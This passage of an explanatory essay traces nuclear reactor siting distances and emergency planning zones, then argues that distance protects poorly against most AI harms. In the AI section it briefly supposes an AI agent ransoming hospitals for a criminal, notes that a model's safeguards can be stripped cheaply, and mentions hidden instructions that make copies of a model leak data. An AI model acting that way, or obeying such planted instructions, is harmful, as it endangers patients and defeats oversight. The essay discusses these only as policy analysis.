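Most of the assumptions exaggerated the dose, and DiNunno and colleagues estimated by how much. The leak would slow as steam in the building condensed, so assuming a constant rate might overstate doses by a factor of 5 to 10. Shifts in the wind over several days might reduce doses by a factor of 2 to 50. About three-quarters of the time, better mixing would cut them by a factor of 5 to 1,000.

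The distances were based on cautious assumptions about the weather, but also on a more important, optimistic assumption that the containment building would hold and leak only slowly. If the building failed at the start, the consequences would be greater by "many orders of magnitude", according to the paper. For iodine-131 alone, releasing all the airborne material at once would put about 87 times as much into the wind as the slow leak does.

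They were also partly worked out backwards. The paper's stated purpose was to produce distances "generally consistent with current siting practices", and Parillo quotes a history of the period in which former staff recalled looking for assumptions that would fit nearly all the sites the AEC had already approved. Still, when DiNunno and colleagues compared their results with 15 actual or proposed reactors, five had an exclusion area or a population center distance smaller than the calculated one. Indian Point, one of the five, had an exclusion distance of 0.3 miles, compared with a calculated 0.48. Officials may have worked backwards in the same way at the Slovnaft refinery.

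### Why one and one-third, and why 25 rem?

The AEC required the population center distance partly to account for accidents worse than the one in the calculation. It considered such accidents highly improbable but conceivable, and it doubted that anyone could protect a whole city in time. It also wanted to limit the total dose across large populations, which a test based on one person at a boundary cannot do. No single criterion met both aims, but the AEC added the extra third because, for several projects it had evaluated, this roughly satisfied them and matched existing practice. The rule adds that a greater distance may be necessary for very large cities.

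In 1960 Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff privately told the safeguards advisers that the "real basis" for the city distance assumed a release with no containment and a dose at the city's edge that would kill half the people exposed to it. In its published draft of 1961, the AEC put this more gently, as an aim that the number of people killed "should not be catastrophic" even in an accident worse than those considered credible. Several commenters disliked the wording, and the AEC left it out of the final rule.

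However, the extra third adds little protection on its own. In the paper's dispersion model, moving a person one-third further away reduces the dose by about 35 percent, which is small compared with an 87-fold increase in the release. A city got most of its protection from the low population zone, which was already miles wide.

American radiation experts thought a nuclear worker could receive 25 rem once in a lifetime, in an emergency, without it counting towards the worker's record. The AEC borrowed the number but denied that it was an acceptable dose for the public, and did not expect neighbours of a site that passed the test to receive it. DiNunno and colleagues explain that it was a reference value for comparing sites, and that it made sense only for reactors where a major accident was already exceedingly unlikely.

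The thyroid limit of 300 rem had even less justification. Parillo, a reactor engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. The radiation standards of the time implied a limit of 150 rem. A 1959 AEC report acknowledged that small children might receive two or three times the adult thyroid dose, with some chance of cancer later.

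In 1996 the NRC replaced both limits, for new plants, with a single limit of 25 rem on the total dose, in which the dose to each organ is weighted by its contribution to overall risk. The thyroid's weight is 3 percent, so a thyroid dose of more than 800 rem could pass if nothing else contributed. Parillo concludes that new reactors face a looser test than the earliest ones did, and in 2019 petitioned the NRC, as a private individual, for an optional limit of 10 rem.

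### Can better equipment replace distance?

Part 100 never set a fixed distance in miles. The draft rule had included the sample calculation, and many commenters objected that this overemphasised isolation and left too little room for engineered safeguards, the equipment that limits an accident's effects. The AEC moved the calculation into the separate paper and told applicants they could argue from other considerations. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had also called it unwise, in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* (1960), to put detailed numerical criteria in a regulation at such an early stage. In an earlier letter that Parillo reproduces, the committee worried that an applicant with an officially approved number would stop looking for problems with the site.

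Because the dose test has adjustable inputs, an applicant can reduce the required distance by adding safety equipment. DiNunno and colleagues did not count water sprays or air filters inside the containment in their calculation, but estimated that these could cut the airborne iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. Even a tenfold cut would shrink the low population zone of a 1,500-megawatt reactor from 13.3 miles to about 2.9, and its area to less than a twentieth of its original size.

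This trade-off is a good one if the equipment works. In 1966, reviewers of two large reactors realised that a melted core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment building. Engineers jokingly called this sequence the China syndrome. Every siting calculation had relied on the building to hold in such an accident.

The reactor maker General Electric proposed to make emergency cooling so reliable that the containment would never have to withstand a full meltdown. Beck replied that the company was missing the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The AEC refused to relax containment in exchange for better cooling, as Wellock recounts, but it did soften its draft requirement that the building survive a complete failure of the cooling system. From then on, the AEC argued that reactors were safe because severe accidents were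 improbable, though nobody could calculate the probability with any confidence. In the mid-1960s, one contractor estimated the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 per year of reactor operation. A second estimate for the same study put it between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year.

By the late 1970s some people at the NRC thought the trading of distance for safety equipment had gone too far, because filters, sprays and double containments could make almost any site pass. The agency set up a Siting Policy Task Force, which reported in August 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The task force accepted that letting equipment compensate for a poor site had produced better plants. But it said this practice had also made isolation less of a priority, and that some risk would always remain from accidents that no designer had planned for.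 It recommended minimum distances and limits on nearby population that were independent of the plant's design, but loose enough not to rule out nuclear power across whole regions of the country.

Congress agreed and in 1980 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to separate siting from design and to write population criteria. That July, in *Modification of the Policy and Regulatory Practice Governing the Siting*, the NRC asked for comments on seven of the task force's nine recommendations. Staff stopped work on the rule in mid-1981, according to the NRC's *Siting Policy Reformulation*, and in December the commissioners postponed it to wait for more research on accident releases and for a general safety goal.

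The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finally proposed fixed distances in 1992, and commenters again objected. In one response the NRC compiled, a private individual argued that the old rules had worked well for thirty years by combining tight containments with moderate distances and some flexibility. The NRC restored the dose test. Its 1996 rule formally separated siting from design by moving the dose calculation to another part of the regulations, but approval of a site still depends partly on the reactor's design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-seismic siting criteria*, an applicant must show that the site meets the dose limits "for the type of facility proposed".

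The flexible approach has advantages. A fixed distance gives a company no reason to install better filters, and it treats a well-designed reactor the same as a poorly designed one. In 1988 the NRC rejected a petition for fixed limits because it judged that they would restrict siting without much increase in protection. That may be true of the accidents included in the calculation, but the task force was concerned about the accidents left out, and the record of the 1960s supports that concern. Engineers had relied on containment, found that a meltdown could break it, and then relied on probability estimates that differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The protection provided by a mile of empty land does not depend on any of those estimates. A modest fixed minimum, which the dose test could lengthen but never shorten, would keep most of the incentive for good design while protecting people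 against mistakes in the analysis.

### Small reactors near cities

The same dispute has returned with small reactors. Advocates want to build them near the cities and factories that would use their power and heat, and argue that a small core contains less radioactive material and is easier to cool. The 1962 arithmetic partly supports them. A 50-megawatt reactor needs a low population zone that extends only 1.4 miles from the reactor, and a town of 25,000 could start 1.9 miles away. Thirty such reactors on separate sites would have the same total power as one 1,500-megawatt reactor, but their low population zones would together cover about a third as much land.

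The saving is less certain if the thirty stand side by side. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, which in July 2026 still referred applicants to the 1962 paper, covers linked reactors, where an accident in one could affect the safety of another. Applicants must size the zones as if all the linked reactors released their radioactive material at once, unless they can justify a smaller release.

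American rules are moving towards the advocates' position. The 1996 siting criteria favour areas of low population density. They allow exceptions for safety, environmental, economic or other reasons, but only at sites away from very densely populated centres. In March 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules intended for any reactor technology. Section 53.530 allows a reactor at a more populated site if the benefits to society justify the risks.

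In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed extending this test to reactors licensed under the older rules. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* keeps the preference for sparsely populated areas but would permit denser ones where an assessment of societal risks and benefits supports it. It would also sort reactors into two tiers. Tier 1 reactors would have to meet entry criteria set out in separate guidance, and would follow the less prescriptive siting rules that now cover testing reactors and plants whose owners applied before 1997. All other power reactors would be in Tier 2, under the stricter rules. The NRC argues that the present system doesn't account for a reactor's type, size or possible radiation releases.

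The proposal was open to comment for 45 days, and the final version could differ. Much depends on how the NRC compares risks and benefits, which it left to guidance it had not yet written. The benefits of a reactor near a city, such as cheaper heat and shorter power lines, are fairly easy to estimate. The risk is harder to estimate because it depends on the probability of a severe accident in a design that may never have operated. The people who live closest would bear most of that risk.

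The proposal also responds to a presidential order of May 2025 that told the NRC to focus on "credible, realistic risks", but the AEC added the population center distance in 1962 because of accidents that it did not consider credible. The AEC also expected the safeguards for unproven designs, "either site isolation or engineered features", to reflect the lack of operating experience. Many of the small reactors that developers now want to build near cities lack that experience, so under the 1962 principle they would need extra distance or extra equipment until some of them had run for years.

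## What do emergency planning zones add to siting?

Siting rules limit how many people live near a reactor. An emergency planning zone is the area around a nuclear plant where officials prepare to protect residents in an emergency. Evacuation moves people out of the hazard's reach, while sheltering leaves them within it but makes them less vulnerable. In Haddon's terms, a siting distance is passive protection, while a planning zone is active protection, because it works only if someone acts in time.

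American nuclear plants have two emergency planning zones. The first extends about 10 miles from the reactor and covers the airborne plume, which can harm people who breathe it or stand near it. The second extends about 50 miles and covers food and water. A typical precaution there is to move dairy cows from pasture to stored feed. Both distances come from NRC and EPA's *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (NUREG-0396, 1978).

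### Where the 10 miles came from

In 1976 state radiation officials asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to name the worst accident they should plan for. The possible answers ranged from no planning, since a serious release was unlikely, to planning for the worst release physically possible. Instead of picking one accident, NUREG-0396, the task force's report, considered how far harmful doses would reach in a range of accidents and used probability to set sensible bounds.

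It measured harm against protective action guides, the projected doses at which officials should act. At the time, these were 1 to 5 rem to the whole body and 5 to 25 rem to the thyroid. They were far below the siting limits of 25 and 300 rem because officials have to act before anyone is hurt.

The task force began with the serious accidents that a plant's safety equipment is supposed to contain. If a reactor only just met the 25 rem limit at a boundary one mile away, and the dose fell with distance as in the 1962 siting calculation, the dose further out would be:

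dose at 10 miles = 25 ÷ 10^1.5 = 0.8 rem

This dose is slightly below the lowest whole-body guide. The thyroid dose would be about 9.6 rem, between the lower and upper guides. The NRC and EPA also collected the licensing calculations for 129 reactors. In these calculations, no site had doses above the upper guides beyond 10 miles, and more than 70 percent of plants stayed below the lower guides.

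Core melts were harder to deal with. A 1975 government study had estimated their probability at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with large uncertainty. If a core melted, the chance that doses would exceed the guides was about 70 percent at two miles, 40 percent at five and 30 percent at ten. The yearly chance of exceeding them ten miles from a given reactor was therefore about 0.3 × 1/20,000, or 1.5 in 100,000.

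The task force knew that almost a third of core melts could require action outside the zone. It accepted this because most early deaths would occur inside the zone, within about 10 miles, even if the containment failed and released its contents straight into the air. Further out, the choice between evacuation and shelter made little difference to early deaths or injuries. The task force also expected officials to extend their response if necessary, using the same people and communications.

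There were practical reasons to make the emergency planning zone the same size for all plants. The low population zone used in siting depends on safety equipment, and NRC and EPA pointed out that if the equipment fails, that zone "has no meaning" as a guide to where people need protection. Planners could adjust the 10-mile circle to fit roads, hills and county borders. They did not have to build fallout shelters, stockpile clean clothing or include the public in drills.

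### Why food needs a larger zone

Grazing cows collect radioactive iodine from a wide area of grass and pass it into their milk. For the same amount of iodine-131 in the air, drinking the milk can give the thyroid about 300 times the dose of breathing the air. The federal guide for milk was then 10 rem to the thyroid, which would have given a zone with a radius of about 25 miles. But the task force expected new guidance to recommend precautions at only 1.5 rem to an infant's thyroid, so it chose 50 miles. It also reasoned that shifting winds and fallout along the way would usually limit contamination beyond that distance. For the same reactors, the stricter guide doubled the zone's radius and quadrupled its area.

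For a large reactor, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a precautionary zone of 3 to 5 kilometres, where people should act before any significant release. In a second zone, reaching roughly 15 to 30 kilometres, plant conditions and monitoring guide urgent action. Wider planning distances cover later relocation and food. The American plume zone extends 16 kilometres, near the lower end of the range for the second zone.

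### What a zone needs to work

Drawing a circle on a map protects nobody by itself. A working zone needs six things:

- **Warning time.** NUREG-0396 assumed that a release could begin between half an hour and a day after the accident started, and that the plume would take one to four hours to travel 10 miles.
- **A known population.** Planners need to know how many people live in the zone, and where the schools, hospitals and nursing homes are.
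- **A responsible authority.** The plant's operator recommends what to do, but a governor or another public official makes the decision.
- **Routes.** People need roads out, or buildings that offer good shelter. The 1978 calculations showed almost no early deaths or injuries if evacuation began within an hour.
- **Drills.** Emergency workers have to practise together, especially in passing on the first warning.
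- **A trigger for action.** Officials agree beforehand which projected dose, or which condition inside the reactor, will start the response.

### What happened at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Japan had planned for evacuation within about 10 kilometres. That evening the prefecture ordered people within two kilometres to leave, and half an hour later the national government extended this to three. The government widened the area to 10 kilometres the next morning and to 20 that evening. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. In April it added places further out, mainly to the north-west, where a resident might have received 2 rem in a year.

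Most residents had enough warning to leave before the largest releases, but several other conditions were missing. Many people learned of the accident only when they heard the evacuation order, and some moved again each time the evacuation zone grew. Officials in the town of Namie, who had not seen the government's forecasts of the plume, sent residents towards the area where the plume later came down. Hospitals had no workable plan for moving their patients. At least 50 patients and nursing-home residents died during the evacuation or soon afterwards, some after hours on buses without medical care.

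The number of evacuees from Fukushima prefecture peaked at about 165,000, including people who had left voluntarily or lost their homes to the tsunami. Officials have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to indirect effects of the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and the strain of displacement. Not all of these deaths resulted from the nuclear evacuation, but neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed far more people, has recorded fewer than 1,000 indirect deaths. This suggests that the long nuclear displacement caused many of the deaths in Fukushima.

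The radiation deaths avoided were probably fewer. In its 2013 report, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated that evacuation had spared adults up to about 5 rem. If all of the roughly 78,000 residents within 20 kilometres had avoided the full 5 rem, evacuation would have prevented about 195 deaths, using the usual estimate of five cancer deaths for every 10,000 people who each receive one rem. This overstates the benefit in the first year, since most people would have received less than 5 rem, but it leaves out doses avoided in later years.

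Experts still disagree about how much of the evacuation was justified. In 2017 Philip Thomas of the University of Bristol and colleagues compared the cost of relocation with the life expectancy it saved, and concluded that none of the long-term relocation was worthwhile. Defenders of the first evacuation orders answer that nobody knew in March 2011 how large the releases would be, or that the wind would carry most of the material out to sea. Children also had more to gain from leaving. The UN committee estimated that some infants avoided thyroid doses of up to about 75 rem, enough to raise their risk of thyroid cancer.

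These arguments are mostly about different decisions. Moving healthy families away for a few days was a reasonable precaution, especially for those with small children. There is a much stronger case against moving frail patients without medical support, and against keeping people away for years from places with low doses.

### Can protective action do more harm than good?

American regulators took up this question after Thomas McKenna petitioned them in 2020. McKenna wanted the rules to ensure that protective actions in a general emergency, the most serious class of reactor emergency, would probably do more good than harm. McKenna estimated that displacement after such a declaration may cause 12 times as many deaths among the public as the radiation from a representative accident. Relocation ordered because projected doses exceed the federal guides was estimated to cause 24 to 600 deaths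 for every radiation death it prevents, depending heavily on the assumptions.

The NRC notice *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (July 2025) accepted part of the argument. The agency's 2021 research supported the claim that prolonged displacement kills vulnerable people and may cause more deaths than the radiation. Its earlier studies had found that evacuations saved lives in many kinds of emergency, but had not examined long displacement. The NRC denied that its guidance would lead to excessive evacuation, but it agreed to consider adding a rule to its regulations stating that protective actions should do more good than harm.

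Beyond Nuclear and the Nuclear Energy Oversight Project generally opposed the petition. Critics cited the greater sensitivity of children and fetuses to radiation and the uncertainties of sheltering in place. The point about children is a good one because a comparison of deaths gives little weight to thyroid cancer, which most patients survive. Another comment warned that the change would weaken defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. The NRC replied that emergency planning would remain an independent layer.

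The notice also questioned the speed of the present system. Operators must be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and they normally recommend protective actions in the same message. This deadline is based on a 1975 assumption that a release could begin within 30 minutes. According to the NRC, newer studies indicate that more time would be available. A few extra hours could give a nursing home time to arrange ambulances or decide that its residents are safer indoors.

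### Can the zone stop at the fence?

In November 2023 the NRC adopted section 50.160, a performance-based alternative to its older emergency planning rules. It applies to small modular reactors below 1,000 thermal megawatts, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and certain research and other non-power facilities. The rule replaces the fixed plume zone with a scalable one. Operators must show in drills that their emergency plans work, but they have more freedom in how to achieve this. According to the Federal Register's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), the rule also requires an analysis of nearby facilities whose hazards could disrupt the emergency plan.

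The size of the zone depends on two criteria. The first is where a person could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours, given the accident's likelihood, source term and timing, and the weather. The second is where people would need prompt protection that officials had decided on in advance. If the resulting area lies within the site boundary, the zone can end there, and the federal government no longer has to judge whether local plans outside the boundary are adequate. A rare accident could still expose neighbours to more than 1 rem.

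The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposal, which would also loosen the siting rules, would open section 50.160 to reactors of every type and size. Plume zones would generally extend two to ten miles, but reactors below 300 thermal megawatts could end theirs at the site boundary without extensive analysis. Any plant could ask for a case-by-case decision. The fixed 50-mile food zone would disappear, but operators would still have to plan for contaminated food and water. The proposal was not yet final on 22 October 2026, when the agency completed its first major reactor rule under the same presidential order, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

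The case for smaller zones is that newer accident studies project slower and smaller releases than the 1975 study did, and that a small reactor holds less radioactive material. A two-mile circle also has one twenty-fifth the area of a ten-mile one, so far fewer people would face a precautionary evacuation that might hurt them. In an NRC press release (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh promised to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The agency adds that officials could still expand their response during an accident, and that zones of this size match the IAEA's precautionary zone. That comparison omits the much larger second zone that the IAEA also recommends.

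Improvised evacuations have had mixed results. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, Soviet authorities moved about 135,000 people from within 18 miles, apparently without a plan for the site. The NRC's *Task CH4*, a review of the accident's lessons for emergency planning, called the response generally effective and saw no need for larger American zones. But the evacuation of Pripyat, the nearest city, began about 36 hours after the release started, and about 24,000 people in the worst areas received an estimated 35 to 55 rem. At Fukushima, frail patients suffered because of the lack of preparation.

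The main argument for keeping a larger zone as a backstop is that, like a fixed minimum siting distance, it still protects people if the safety analysis is wrong. Under section 50.160, an error about how a new reactor fails could lead to both a weak safeguard and a zone that is too small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks applicants to consider a range of accidents, and its draft guidance covers severe earthquakes and attacks. The agency also acknowledges that the distance at which a low dose occurs can vary by kilometres from one calculation to another. It cites this variation as a reason not to treat 1 rem as a strict boundary, but the variation is also a reason to leave a margin.

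The proposal would also weaken some planning requirements. Operators would no longer have to estimate population changes between ten-yearly censuses or update their evacuation times when the population grew. The operator of an existing plant would need the agreement of state, local and tribal authorities before asking to change its zone. An applicant for a new plant would only have to coordinate with those authorities and describe that contact. HEAL Utah's *Standing up for our communities, again*, a campaign group's appeal for public comments, asks for strong emergency planning support and a right for communities to refuse new reactors.

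The evidence of harm from evacuation supports shrinking the area in which everyone leaves at once. It gives much less support to shrinking the area covered by an emergency plan, since a good plan can have nursing home residents shelter in place. A small zone for immediate evacuation inside a larger one for sheltering, monitoring and selective evacuation would reduce the harm from evacuation while keeping the wider area covered by a plan.

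### Which of these conditions depend on geography?

Evacuation routes depend on distance more than warning time does, because people need somewhere safer to go and a way to get there. Warning time depends only partly on distance. It includes the hours the plume takes to arrive, but also the time before the release, which depends on the reactor and on how quickly its operators recognise the trouble.

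Emergency planners for a reactor can identify the exposed population from addresses, and they can usually tell from county and state borders which officials are responsible. This works because the hazard has a fixed location and its effects spread outward from there. For a hazard without a fixed location, planners would need some other record of who could be harmed and who had the power to act.

Drills and triggers do not depend on geography. People can rehearse their response to any failure they can simulate. A trigger needs only an observable warning sign, a threshold agreed beforehand, and someone with the authority to act when it is crossed.

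## Why does distance fail against most AI harms, and where does location still help?

Safety distances work around tanks and reactors because four things are usually true:

1. The hazard has a site, so there is a point to measure from.
2. Its effect weakens with distance.
3. Officials can identify the people exposed, usually by counting who lives within a given radius.
4. The source stays put, so a distance measured today will still protect people next year.

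A chlorine tank meets all four conditions. Most AI systems fail at least one of them, and many fail all four.

### An attack on hospitals abroad

Suppose a criminal in one country pays to use an AI agent running in a data centre in a second country. The agent searches the internet for hospitals with an outdated remote-login program and finds 40 in a third country. It breaks in, locks the patient records and leaves a ransom demand. Ambulances then take patients to other hospitals, which soon fill up.

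Something similar happened without AI in May 2017, when WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, spread to about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, but only 34 of these had infected machines. The other 46 were still disrupted, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution.

The data centre in the example is a physical building, so the police could raid it. But clearing the land around it would not protect the hospitals' patients, because the criminal reaches the agent through the internet and the agent reaches the hospitals the same way.

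Unlike a gas cloud, the attack also doesn't weaken with distance. Equipment along the route regenerates the signal and corrects errors, so a malicious file can arrive 10,000 kilometres away unchanged. The journey through a fibre-optic cable takes about a twentieth of a second, which makes no difference to an attack that lasts for hours.

Some AI harms do end in a physical effect that weakens with distance. If a terrorist followed a model's advice to make a poison gas, the gas would thin as it drifted. But people's safety would depend on their distance from the place of release, not from the model, and nobody would know that place beforehand.

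The people exposed are also hard to identify. An address is enough to show that a family lives too close to a tank. In the attack, the exposed hospitals are the ones with the outdated program, and the list changes whenever one of them installs an update. Security companies can find many of the vulnerable machines by scanning the internet, but that does not identify the patients. Someone whose operation the hospital cancels may never have used an AI model. Patients at nearby hospitals that become overcrowded suffer too, even if the computers there are secure.

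Finally, the source can move. Moving a tank by truck leaves the old site empty, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, because a model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called its weights. If the developer has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, a criminal can run the model on rented computers and switch to others to avoid the police. A copy may also be more dangerous than the original. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that anyone with some extra training data can remove a model's safeguards easily and cheaply.

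The lack of attenuation also helps defenders. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can close the criminal's account from another continent and stop the agent in all 40 hospitals at once, although files already locked will stay locked. A chemical plant's operator can't recall a chlorine cloud this way. Once the criminal has a copy of the model, the developer can no longer stop the agent by closing the account.

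### One fault in many places

Distance also keeps accidents separate. A fire at a refinery in Rotterdam does not start another in Marseille, so Marseille can send fuel and firefighters. But systems that share a component can all fail at once because of it, however far apart they are. This is called correlated failure.

Suppose ten hospitals each have their own records system, and each system fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. Two or more will fail on the same day about once in 60 years, and all ten almost never. If the hospitals instead share one system that is just as reliable, all ten will fail together about once every 2.7 years. The average loss is the same in both cases:

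10 hospitals × 365 days × 1/1,000 = 3.65 hospital-days per year

A patient at any one hospital is equally likely to find the records unavailable whether hospitals share a system or run separate ones. With separate systems, the patient can almost always go to another hospital, but when a shared system fails there is nowhere else to go. The Dutch focus areas around chemical sites exist for a similar reason.

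The clearest example so far was caused by a faulty software update, not by an AI model. The security company CrowdStrike sent the update to its customers on 19 July 2024. Its software runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than one percent of the total.

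The effects were much larger than you would expect from that percentage, because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that run critical services. Nadeau, in *Recent CrowdStrike outage*, puts the number of subscribers at nearly 30,000 and lists airlines, banks, hospitals, police departments and emergency call centres among those disrupted. A regulator who measured exposure by counting computers would have missed nearly all of this, because people could be affected without owning one, as stranded airline passengers were.

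CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the fix. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person, so distance slowed the repair even though it had done nothing to limit the damage. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, an example of Haddon's separation in time rather than in space. CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once, and it later promised to release such updates in stages.

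A widely used AI model could fail in the same way. Copies of a model are identical, so a hidden instruction that makes one copy leak data will probably work on the others. A fault in a model could also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, since the model may keep running for weeks while giving wrong answers. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) describes over-dependence on AI in critical infrastructure as a possible source of significant vulnerability, though not a threat to human survival. Spreading the hospitals out would not reduce this dependence, but using different models might, if they did not share the same flaw.

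### Distance fails in industry too

Industrial hazards sometimes fail to meet the same four conditions, and distance then protects people poorly. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto hill farms in Wales, Scotland and northern England. North Wales is about 2,300 kilometres from the reactor, nearly thirty times the radius of the American planning zone for food. The government restricted sheep sales from almost 10,000 British farms and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012. Fallout weakened with distance on average, but a wet hillside could receive far more than a dry valley much closer to the reactor.

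Water can carry a poison further than air does. In November 1986, firefighters put out a blaze at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel, Switzerland, and the runoff carried pesticides into the Rhine. The pesticides killed eels for about 400 kilometres downstream. A family living a kilometre from the warehouse but uphill from the river was safer from them than a German town that drew its water from the Rhine.

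A safety distance around a site also does little to protect people from a hazard in transit. In July 2013 an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Keeping oil depots away from homes could not protect the town, because the railway ran through the middle of it. The Seveso directive largely leaves transport outside hazardous sites to other rules. After the Mari explosion in Cyprus, where the power was cut likewise depended on the electricity grid rather than on distance from the base.

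These cases make AI look less unusual. Rivers, railways and power grids have long carried harm past safety distances, and computer networks do so more often and much faster. Most people harmed by a chlorine leak are near the tank, whereas most AI harms normally reach people through networks.

### Where location still limits AI

Driverless taxis are the best example of AI for which location matters, because a car can only hit people near it. In California, regulators approve the areas and conditions in which a company may carry passengers without a driver. When Cruise received its first permit to charge for such rides, in 2022, it could use only certain San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. The permit limited exposure by place and also by time, since few people are out walking at 3 a.m.

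Limiting driverless taxis to an approved area protects people outside it and lets regulators learn from a small area before they allow a larger one. It does much less for people inside. In October 2023, after the state had approved service throughout San Francisco at all hours, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The boundary also doesn't prevent many cars from failing together for the same reason. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, many taxis run by Waymo, another driverless-car company, stopped in the road at about the same time.

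Driverless taxis also spread into existing towns, rather than having towns grow towards them as chemical plants do. A regulator can refuse to enlarge the taxis' operating area without buying anybody's house, so this limit is much cheaper to keep than the French buyout zones.

Drone makers use geofencing, which is software that compares a drone's position with a map and stops it from crossing a boundary. After a drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, its manufacturer, DJI, issued an update to block flights over central Washington. Geofencing works well against careless pilots who do not know they are near an airport, but determined ones can alter the software or build a drone without it. The manufacturer can also remove the limit. In January 2025 DJI stopped blocking most flights in restricted American airspace and began showing pilots a warning instead, which replaced a passive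 protection, in Haddon's terms, with an active one that relies on the pilot's decision.

### How far may an autonomous weapon go?

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons and allows the rest only where there are no civilians, with limits on the duration, scale and geographic scope of their use.

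The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives a legal reason to limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates. A commander who activates one does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. To comply with the laws of war, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any moment while it is active. That is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

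Limiting how long a weapon can operate also limits how far it can travel. In 30 minutes, a weapon flying at 100 kilometres per hour could reach any point within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. If it switched itself off after six minutes, it could reach only 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Cutting the time to a fifth cuts the area the commander has to assess to one twenty-fifth.

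Armed forces already follow some of these limits. The ICRC says they use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and that many of the weapons are fixed in place. It warns that these constraints are loosening.

Landmines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, are a discouraging precedent. A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons required armies to fence, mark and guard any area containing long-lasting anti-personnel mines. But fences need guards, and a mine can remain dangerous for decades after the guards have left. Many governments decided that the protocol was not enough, and a separate treaty banned anti-personnel mines altogether the following year.

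UN talks on autonomous weapons have included geographic limits for several years. In 2023 a group of government experts concluded that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of autonomous operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), went further and would have had states keep each weapon within "a defined perimeter". The experts adopted a final report by consensus in September 2026, but Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said at the same preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, which also records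 Austria's complaint.

On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a limit.

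Even a binding perimeter would protect civilians outside it but not a farmer who walked in or a soldier inside who was trying to surrender. It would also be hard to draw for a weapon made of separate parts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the definition in the September report, which covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together". In a network, one sensor might spot a target, a computer elsewhere might confirm it and a third unit might fire, and these roles could change during the fighting. A perimeter around one launcher would do little about a faulty program that chose targets for twenty launchers.

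### Disconnected networks and withheld products

Some organisations keep their most sensitive computers on an isolated network, with no connection to the internet. If the hospitals in the earlier example had kept their records on such a network, the agent could not have reached them from abroad. This would have been inconvenient, because a doctor at another hospital could not have reached the records either.

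Isolating a computer network doesn't protect it if someone carries infected data into it. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's isolated uranium plant at Natanz, probably after someone brought it in on a USB drive. It also spread to roughly 100,000 computers worldwide but did almost no damage to them, because it attacked only equipment set up like that at Natanz. Matching centrifuges on another continent would therefore have been at greater risk than an office computer in the same town as the plant.

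Companies and governments can also keep an AI product out of a whole country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Such a block can protect local people's data and spare users from the product's mistakes, but users can get around it by routing their connection through another country. It also doesn't protect people who are harmed without using the product. During the block, an Italian hospital could still receive a fraudulent email written with ChatGPT in another country.

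### Are nuclear comparisons any use?

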